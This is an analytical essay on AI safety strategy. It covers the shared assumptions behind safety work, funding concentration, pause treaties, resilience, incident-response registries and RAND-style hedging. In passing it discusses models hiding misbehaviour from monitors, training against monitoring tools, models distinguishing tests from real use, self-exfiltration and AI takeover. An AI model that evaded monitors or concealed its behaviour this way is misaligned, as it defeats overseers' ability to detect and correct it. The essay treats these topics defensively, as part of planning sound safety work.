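The field may have about three separate routes to safety. Training could make AI systems safe, people could detect a dangerous system and stop it in time, or governments could agree not to build it. These routes back each other up, since any one might be enough. But all three need progress to be gradual in some sense, so the charge of shared assumptions applies to them in full. Counting by route also means that a sixth kind of evaluation adds to the second route but doesn't create a fourth.

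### How much do they depend on the same conditions?

Efforts can depend on a shared assumption to different degrees. In the worked example, each effort fails 90% of the time if the assumption is false. If each failed only 50% of the time in that case, the chance that all four fail would drop from 13% to 1.4%. Whether projects need an assumption or merely benefit from it can therefore matter more than how many projects there are.

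Alignment training may be less fragile than the table suggests. Forethought notes that current models learn a lot about human values from human text, which might make them easier to align than, say, systems trained from scratch to win strategy games. Some of this advantage might survive a jump in capability if the method stayed the same. I wouldn't put much weight on this hope, because a model can understand human values without sharing them.

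The lines may also share assumptions beyond these three. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, point out that most safety research aims to safeguard individual systems, on the assumption that general AI will arrive as a single system. They think it might first appear as a "patchwork", a group of less general agents with complementary skills that work together. They propose letting such agents deal with each other only inside controlled markets, with audits, reputations and human oversight.

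Existing agents could become much more capable by working together, without anyone training a new model. This would weaken several lines of safety work at once, because evaluations usually test one model and compute thresholds apply to the training of one model. The Hugging Face attack was a small example of cooperation that OpenAI hadn't intended.

### How doubtful are the conditions?

Defenders of current practice can point to evidence for the assumptions, but it is stronger for some than for others. Capability trends have been fairly steady, which is fair evidence that progress is smooth, though it is no longer slow by most standards. The evidence that warnings work is weaker, because staff at OpenAI noticed trouble three times before the July attack and OpenAI misread all three warnings. The evidence that governments can be relied on is also weaker, because the US government took a leading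 model off the market within days but improvised the intervention.

But an assumption can be very likely and still account for most of the danger. If the shared assumption in the worked example had a 95% chance of being true, all four backups would fail 3.4% of the time, and 96% of that risk would come from the case where the assumption is false. At 99%, that share would still be about 80%. The assumption would have to be about 99.8% certain before half of the risk came from the case where it is true. Nobody can be that sure about the pace of AI progress or the behaviour of governments.

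This result depends on all four efforts failing together only 0.16% of the time when the assumption is true, so nearly all the remaining risk comes from cases where it is false. That figure is much too optimistic for a field that relies on chains of steps, where a lot can go wrong even if the assumption holds.

### How much effort covers the other case?

Nobody publishes a breakdown of safety spending by the assumptions behind it, so the evidence is indirect. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset of events and grants from 2005 to June 2026, lists about $764 million in grants. Of that, $326 million went to field-building, such as fellowships, funds and new institutions. Field-building isn't a bet on any assumption until the people it supports choose what to work on.

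Work on foundations and strategy, which includes theory meant to apply to systems unlike today's, fell from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety rose to about 60%. This is a big shift towards research on current models, which is useful for future models only if those are fairly similar to today's. Government funding has also exceeded philanthropic funding since about 2023, so some of the field's funding now depends on functioning states.

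The dataset has large gaps. It itemises about $335 million in grants from 2024 to mid-2026, while the largest private funder says it committed $351 million in 2025 alone. It lists only about $1 million in grants for interpretability, probably because companies and investors pay for much of that work. Event counts also depend on how thoroughly someone searched each period.

According to an analysis quoted in Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks*, evaluations and benchmarking received 68% of the $28 million in technical safety grants that the same funder had on record for 2024. If that is right, about two-thirds of the money went to work that depends on both gradual progress and recognisable warnings. But this is a second-hand figure for a single year, and the funder's budget has since grown several times over.

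Some funders pay for other possibilities. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that Jaan Tallinn, who funds much of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, favours speed limits on AI, veto committees and off-switches. Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme, has Yudkowsky and Soares among its evaluators, and neither expects the trends that matter to be smooth. Together the two programmes expect to give about $109 million in 2026, or 6% of the total that Manifund lists. This share is only a rough indication, because not all of that money will go to unusual bets and some grants from other funders will, but it suggests that the fourth premise is broadly right.

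### Should the other case be covered at all?

Perhaps the field is right to neglect the possibility of a sudden jump. If nothing can be done about one, money spent preparing for it is wasted, and it would be better to focus on cases where effort can change the outcome. People who think this way multiply a scenario's probability by their "leverage" in it, meaning how much good their work would do if it happened.

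Forethought's note applies this reasoning to the arrival of fully automated AI research, comparing arrival by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Many people argue that preparing for the earliest date has the most leverage, because fewer people are doing so and the risk of AI taking control is higher. Forethought replies that a later date leaves more time to build up money, people and understanding. It also estimates that, if AI doesn't take over, the future would be worth 30% to 50% more with arrival in 2035 than in 2027, mainly because a fast takeoff makes an extreme concentration of power more likely.

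So someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to reduce it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers may well manage this, while funders probably have more leverage in the middle scenario, where there is time to spend large sums well. These estimates are rough and concern dates, not jumps, but they show that different people can have the most leverage in different scenarios, which is an argument for spreading effort across them.

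In the worked example, the chance that all fail with four backups in place is 13.25%, and only 0.13 percentage points of this come from the case where the assumption holds. So even a perfect fifth effort aimed at that case could remove at most 0.13 points. A fifth effort like the others would remove 1.4 points, but more than 90% of that reduction would come from its small chance of working when the assumption is false.

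Now suppose a specialised effort is useless if the assumption holds. It would match the fifth ordinary effort if it worked 11% of the time when the assumption is false. If the assumption is false and the ordinary efforts never work, the specialised effort would need to work only about 0.5% of the time. The objection succeeds here only if work done in advance could achieve almost nothing.

The objection is much stronger if the field is a chain. Three links that each work 80% of the time when the assumption holds would still fail as a chain 49% of the time in that case. About two-thirds of the total risk then comes from the expected world. Improving one link from 80% to 90% in that world would remove 5.1 percentage points of total risk. To remove as much, a specialised backup would have to work 26% of the time in the unexpected world, or 33% to 38% if a future saved in the unexpected world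 were worth less by the margin that Forethought estimates between its dates. A backup that worked equally often in both worlds would need to work only about 9% of the time.

| Existing work | Alternative use of the effort | Success rate at which a backup for the unexpected case does as well |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four backups that fail 90% of the time in the unexpected case | Add a similar backup | 11% |
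| Four backups that always fail in the unexpected case | Add a similar backup | 0.5% |
| One chain of three links | Improve a link from 80% to 90% in the expected case | 26% |

The leverage objection can therefore justify a lot of ordinary work, particularly on weak links, but it can't justify ignoring the unexpected case unless preparing for it is nearly hopeless. That preparation may also be useful in other cases. One commenter on the forum essay *Broad timelines* expects work aimed at an early arrival of powerful AI to remain useful if it arrives late, more so than work aimed at a late arrival would if it arrives early.

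Concentrating on winnable cases risks missing other ways to win. Card players call it "playing to your outs" when they are losing and play as if the one card that could save them is coming. In the discussion *Okay, but isn’t “playing to your outs” encouraging people to do crazy…*, a commenter objects that this makes sense only for someone who knows all the ways they could still win. A planner who assumed gradual progress, clear warnings and capable governments, each with an independent 80% chance, would be preparing for a combination with only about a 50% chance of happening. If some of the other futures were also winnable, the planner would have no way of finding out.

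### Who decides

A few people make most of these choices, which depend on guesses about probabilities. Manifund lists about $566 million in AI safety donations for 2025, of which $409 million (72%) came from Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. For 2026, Manifund expects about $1.85 billion in donations, including $1 billion (54%) from Coefficient Giving.

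The effective number of funders, a standard measure of concentration calculated as one divided by the sum of the squared shares, was 1.8 in 2025 and 3.0 in 2026. Both figures are probably too high. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round, and he and Tallinn are both backing Lightcone Commons. The second-largest funder on the list is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI and might find it awkward to fund some criticisms of the company. According to the July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, the other big funders had all been in the field for a long time.

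Coefficient Giving hedges to some extent on when powerful AI will arrive. *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes one team that plans for arrival within a few years, while the organisation's other AI teams hedge across different dates. But a plan for early arrival can still rely on clear warnings or a capable government. To speed up decisions, the organisation also now typically requires approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated the grant. That is sensible if time is short, but it removes people who might have questioned an assumption.

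The forum post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new AI grantmaker at Coefficient Giving would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. The post is a job advertisement, so it may overstate the importance of the role, but the figures are plausible for an organisation that committed $352 million in August alone.

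Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that one dominant funder's blind spots become everyone's. Few other funders could replace it if it dropped a grantee, and Lewars has been in strategy meetings where staff asked what Coefficient Giving would think of an idea. If grantees adjust their plans to suit the funder, projects that look independent may share assumptions that nobody required. Lewars thinks that people hedge against their own mistakes better in separate organisations than in the same office. He acknowledges that he would benefit if donors agreed, since he advises donors and runs a fund.

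Lewars also considers objections to adding funders. If many funders can act alone, a harmful project needs the support of only one to go ahead, which is a real danger in AI safety. He answers that a handful of large funders who share their assessments would be safer than either a hundred funders or one. New funders would also compete for the same few experienced grantmakers, and he concedes that if they all hired people with the same views, having more funders might add little variety.

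## Work that keeps its value when the assumptions are false

Adding funders helps only if some of them fund hedges, meaning work that would still be useful if progress jumped, warnings didn't come or governments couldn't act. Unusual projects are not necessarily hedges. A mathematical research programme that needs 20 years is unusual, but it offers no protection against fast progress. Access controls and logs are ordinary security work, but they would keep most of their value if a new paradigm replaced today's.

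Each hedge also has its own requirements. The table compares five candidates, and every entry is a judgement that supposes work on the hedge began before the assumption failed.

| Hedge | If progress jumps | If no warning comes | If governments can't act | What it needs instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negotiated halt | useful | useful | useless | Verification, and AI that takes a lot of computing power to train |
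| Safety by design or proof | useful | useful | useful if a developer pays | Years of work and a correct definition of "safe" |
| Societal resilience | partly useful | useful | partly useful | Harm that society can absorb |
| Alignment methods in reserve | mostly useless | mostly useless | useful | A moment to switch |
| Response and recovery plans | partly useful | useful | mostly useless | Institutions that survive the harm |

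### Stopping before danger appears

The most direct way to avoid relying on gradual progress and warnings is to stop AI development early. At MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty to do this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They argue that nobody can reliably predict when an AI system will become dangerous. Once somebody has trained a dangerous system, governments would have to control everyone who runs it, which is much harder than controlling the few who can train one.

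Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10^24 calculations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Anyone with more than 16 leading AI chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

The coalition would also restrict research on better algorithms, which is the most controversial part of the proposal. The number of calculations needed to reach a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that rate, in a little over four years a run at the monitoring threshold could match what a run at the upper limit achieves now. A single invention can also speed this up. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the calculations needed by a factor of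 7.2. Scher and colleagues worry that another such invention could come with little warning. So the halt depends on algorithms improving gradually, or not at all, while it lasts, even though it doesn't depend on capability growing gradually before it starts.

Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and expect it to appear once leaders understand the risk. If leaders understand only after a frightening incident, the halt it calls for would also depend on such an incident, even though the treaty's terms don't require one.

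Even a signed agreement may hold for only a limited time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries, one of them six months behind the other. Each is tempted to restart in secret, and the main deterrent is that the other would find out in time to respond. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a later secret restart would progress faster. In Gan's example, the country behind would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.7 months two years later. After 18.9 months, the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, and deterring a cheat then costs more in monitoring than cooperation is worth. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement couldn't start.

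These inputs are illustrative, but they are a problem for the best-known proposal, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In its Plan A, the two countries reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. A five-year pause would outlast all of Gan's examples. A treaty that also limited chips would have more time. Scher and colleagues think a cheater might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled existing chips and the industry that makes them, but they chose to leave the chips in place so that people could keep using today's AI.

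People who take the risks seriously disagree about whether to attempt a halt. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is nowhere near that long, so a slowdown of that length would require an international deal. Amodei's position relies on a recognisable warning that would change Anthropic's mind, while Lifland's relies on the US and Chinese governments reaching a deal.

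### Safer designs and methods in reserve

If a system is safe by design, nobody has to catch it misbehaving. Scientist AI is an attempt to build such a system by giving it no goals. A mathematical proof would go further by showing that a system can't do certain things, whatever input it receives.

The hard part is deciding what to prove. Engineers can state exactly what it means for a program never to write outside its own memory, but nobody can do the same for "this system causes no serious harm", because that depends on how people and institutions react to the system. A proof of the wrong statement could make developers overconfident, and a sudden jump in ability would make any gap in the statement more dangerous.

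Both approaches need years of work and someone willing to accept the safety tax. A halt could provide that time. One condition Scher and colleagues suggest for lifting their proposed halt is that the alignment field has been solving problems successfully for years. A funder who supports both a halt and slow, careful design work is therefore funding two efforts that depend on each other, and if governments never agree to the halt, much of the design work may be finished too late.

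Dung and Mai recommend holding alignment methods in reserve, but this offers little protection if any of the three assumptions other than functioning states is false. Somebody has to notice that the main method has failed, and developers have to switch while they can still retrain the model. Switching may also be slow, because methods such as debate may not be compatible with current ways of training. A reserve method is still useful for ordinary failures, such as a technique that gradually stops working. A developer could avoid switching by training a second, smaller model with the other method from the start. This would cost more, but it would show whether the two methods fail in different circumstances.

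### Resilience and its critics

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, favour a broad portfolio of defences, with alignment as only one part. They call resilience the most neglected part and want to make it central. They think AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, but that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit how fast it transforms society. They also expect very capable models to be widely available, and so expect plans that rely on keeping them out of the wrong hands to keep failing.

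Kapoor and Narayanan had made a longer case for resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They propose AI-assisted security testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, rewards for people who report software flaws, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures need less foresight than most safety work because they help whichever model an attacker uses, and even if the attacker uses no AI. Restricting access to models, by contrast, relies on a single chokepoint, and one breakthrough that made training cheaper could remove it.

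Kapoor and Narayanan's main evidence is the history of computer security. Programs that anyone could download have for years been better than unaided people at finding flaws in software. These programs helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the early internet was still painful, when teenagers could take down leading shopping sites.

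The events of 2026 support both sides. Hugging Face's own security team stopped the July attack. GPT-6 Astra beat AISI's hardest simulated network, but that network had no active defenders.

The journalist Derek Thompson, to whom Kapoor and Narayanan were replying, thinks AI justifies extraordinary government action because its dangers can surprise even its developers. Scher and colleagues object that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker so strongly that defence is hopeless. Even where defenders would eventually win, AI may for a time be able to attack systems that nobody has yet secured. Superintelligence might also create new kinds of weapon.

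The objection is strongest for misaligned AI that takes control, since there might be nobody left to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues do keep alignment in their portfolio, but they doubt that superintelligence would overcome every practical obstacle. As evidence that AI cannot yet do open-ended research, they report that expert reviewers rejected papers that AI agents had written. That result could be out of date within months. So resilience looks like a strong hedge against misuse and survivable accidents, but a weak one against the worst cases.

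Resilience also needs more from governments than it seems to. Kapoor and Narayanan write that it takes legislation, funding, early-warning systems and cooperation between agencies, which the US federal government does badly. They concede that attackers, unlike hospitals, don't have to wait for a slow organisation to adopt a new tool. But partial resilience is still useful. If Congress does nothing, a hospital can still fix its own software, whereas a partly implemented treaty may achieve nothing.

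AI companies have a reason to like resilience, because the burden falls on other people. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* compares building resilience to making electricity safe, one layer of protection at a time. The comparison is reasonable, but it would be bad if resilience became a reason to expect less of developers.

### When prevention has already failed

Besides building resilience to reduce damage across society, the field can plan who will do what once something has gone wrong. Mengesha argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2026) that company frameworks concentrate on prevention and implicitly assume that it will work. They don't cover, for instance, a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but fails to improve itself, leaving everyone unsure how dangerous it is. Cloud providers, power companies and officials would have to discuss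 what to do for the first time during the crisis.

Other fields settle these matters in advance. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. The International Atomic Energy Agency has standard categories for nuclear incidents, so nobody has to argue about terms during an emergency.

Mengesha proposes a similar device for AI, a registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Organisations with good plans might get access to public computing power or government contracts, and an organisation that failed to act on its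 own trigger could forfeit a bond. Mengesha suggests restricting access to the plans, which seems essential, since an attacker who read them would know what to expect.

Few people pay for this kind of preparation because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay. Companies also gain from staying vague, since a published trigger limits their room to bargain with regulators. Mengesha cites experiments in which players must jointly pay to avoid a disaster. When they don't know where the danger point is, cooperation collapses, even among players who want it, because each doubts that the others will pay. Knowing one another's plans should reduce that doubt.

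A registry can work even if nobody foresaw the danger, though somebody still has to recognise the trigger. That should be easier when harm is visible than when the evidence is a strange message in a log. The main weakness is that the plans rely on officials, electricity, communications and courts still working. Mengesha accepts that prevention remains the better investment for existential risks, so response planning is a hedge against disasters that are large but survivable.

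### Signposts, shaping actions and hedging actions

The RAND planning method that supplied the test for a load-bearing assumption also covers how to deal with one. Dewar and colleagues identify the important assumptions, then ask which are vulnerable, meaning that a plausible event could break them within the planning period. The method then has three further steps for each vulnerable assumption.

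- Define signposts. A signpost is an event or threshold that clearly shows the assumption weakening or strengthening. It should be unambiguous and hard to fake.
- Define shaping actions, which an organisation takes now to keep the assumption true (or to break it, if that would be better).
- Define hedging actions, which it takes now to be better prepared if the assumption fails anyway.

Their example is a picnic. The hosts can't stop the rain, but they can clear a space indoors beforehand and carry in the table only if it rains.

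Dewar and colleagues' business example is the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell, which was considering a multibillion-dollar gas platform in the North Atlantic. The project assumed that gas would stay expensive. European countries informally limited Soviet suppliers to 35% of the market, and Shell's planners realised that cheap Soviet gas could flood in if relations improved. They identified politicians and economists who might lead such a change, including Mikhail Gorbachev, whose rise was then a signpost. Shell also assumed that oil would stay expensive, and as a shaping action it began research on a cleaner petrol that it could sell at a higher price. As hedges, it worked to cut the platform's cost and declined to buy oil companies at high prices. When oil prices collapsed, it bought reserves for half of what they had cost six months earlier. This is one company's success story, and Dewar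 and colleagues admit that no short-term result can prove that a planning method works.

To decide which actions can't wait, they ask whether a sign that the assumption is failing will come early enough for the action to take effect. If so, the action can wait for the sign. If not, they ask whether people could still act quickly enough after the failure. If people couldn't, they should consider acting now.

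Hedging can also undermine shaping. Someone facing a wild animal should stand firm and look fierce, because backing away to get a head start may provoke an attack. Lifland's fallback plan has the same problem. He would first seek a deal with China and, if that failed, resume development only as fast as necessary to stay ahead while trying to slow China down. Visible preparations for the fallback could convince China that the United States isn't serious about the deal. Dewar and colleagues suggest keeping such hedges secret or delaying them until the shaping action is clearly failing. Under an AI treaty, secrecy would be worse, because inspectors would be looking for hidden preparations.

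### The method applied to warnings

A developer might base its safety plan on the assumption that danger will give recognisable warnings. That assumption could fail if models learn to hide their behaviour or if staff misread the signs.

The signposts can't rely on models admitting anything, since a model that hides its behaviour could fake them. Three seem more robust:

- The developer stages realistic incidents without telling the staff on duty, and records how many they notice, understand and report upwards.
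- It tracks who finds real incidents first. If outsiders and later searches find more of them than its own alarms do, the alarms are getting worse.
- It measures how well its models can tell tests from real use, as Li and colleagues did.

The last signpost is ambiguous, because a model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. Dewar and colleagues met the same difficulty with the United Nations. One peacekeeping mission would not show that the UN had become the world's policeman, so they advise deciding which collection of events would be a clear sign. The developer could likewise decide in advance to treat the assumption as false if staff miss three of ten staged incidents, or if an outsider discovers a serious incident before the developer does.

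Shaping actions would keep the signs visible. The developer could refuse to train models against the tools that monitor them, because such training may only teach the models to evade those tools. It could also record near misses and have staff pause by default when a severe alarm goes off, as OpenAI now does.

To find hedging actions, Dewar and colleagues recommend describing a world in which an assumption has already failed, in enough detail that people can plan for it. Suppose a model has been misbehaving undetected for a year while passing every test. The developer would wish it had kept records that the model couldn't alter, limited the model's access from the start, and paused at fixed points whether or not anything looked wrong.

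One such pause is Amodei's proposed waiting period, which would bar a much more capable model from helping to build later models for 60 to 90 days, even if tests found no problems. Lifland estimates that this would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five. Anthropic has committed to try a 14-day version, which would cause delays of about two and four weeks, respectively, if it were kept in place. Delaying one big training run by six weeks while other research continued would gain only two or three days. These modeled estimates are uncertain, and even the longest delay is short compared with the years that Lifland thinks are necessary. But a waiting period gives investigators time to look for problems even when they have no reason to suspect any.

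By RAND's timing test, most of these measures can't wait. If warnings stop working, there will probably be no sign of it, and nobody can reconstruct records they never kept. Hedges against a weak government can wait longer, because the repeal of a safety law is public and a company might still have months to replace the law with its own rules.

### How much to spend on hedges

The right amount to spend on a hedge depends on how likely the assumption is to be false, how badly existing work would do in that case, and how much the hedge could achieve. It also depends on the total budget, which is easy to overlook.

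Suppose that the expected future has a probability of 0.8 and the unexpected one 0.2. Disaster is certain in either if nobody prepares for it, and each unit of money halves the remaining risk in the future it's meant for. If a planner has B units and spends h of them on the unexpected future, then

total risk = 0.8 × 2^−(B − h) + 0.2 × 2^−h

This is lowest when the two terms are equal, so that h = (B − 2)/2.

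| Total budget | Best amount for the hedge | Risk with no hedge | Risk with the best hedge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 units | 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 4 units | 1 (25%) | 25% | 20% |
| 6 units | 2 (33%) | 21% | 10% |
| 10 units | 4 (40%) | 20% | 2.5% |

By this calculation, a small field should spend everything on the more likely future, and a growing one should hedge more. AI safety donations are more than tripling in 2026, according to Manifund, so a hedging share that made sense in 2025 may now be too low. The calculation uses invented numbers and leaves out work that helps in both futures, which a planner should usually fund first.

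It also assumes that the first unit of money reduces the remaining risk by the same proportion as any later unit. This is roughly true of resilience, since securing one hospital helps that hospital, but not of a treaty. In Gan's example, monitoring too weak to deter cheating supports no agreement at all. Suppose a funder has four units for hedges and five candidates that each need two units before they do anything. Dividing the money equally among all five achieves nothing, while fully funding two gives both a chance. Dewar and colleagues similarly recommend planning for three to six failed worlds and leaving the rest to later rounds.

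They also advise considering each failed assumption separately, because three assumptions can fail in seven combinations and ten can fail in 1,023. They make exceptions for combinations that clearly matter, and fast progress under an ineffective government seems to be one. Most of the hedges in the first table do badly in that case.

It makes sense to write plans for different levels of political will, as Greenblatt did. A plan that needs only a small team inside one company is worth having even if its chance of success is low, because it might be the only one available. Much of the work is also useful under more than one plan. Better control of untrusted models would help a company whether it acts alone or under a treaty, while chip inspection helps only under a treaty.

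A plan broad enough for every future can be too vague to test. Larsen (2026) complains in *Plan A* that most proposals stay abstract so that they fit many futures, which hides their contradictions. He wants many rival plans, each worked out as a detailed scenario, as his group did for its own. A planner following RAND's advice would write such a scenario for each case where an assumption fails.

Scher and colleagues address low political will differently, by dividing their treaty into stages. It would begin with transparency and confidence-building between governments and add restrictions as support grows. The early stages would be much less burdensome than a halt, and useful even if the later ones never came. They would also let governments practice checking on one another, a skill they couldn't acquire quickly after a frightening event.
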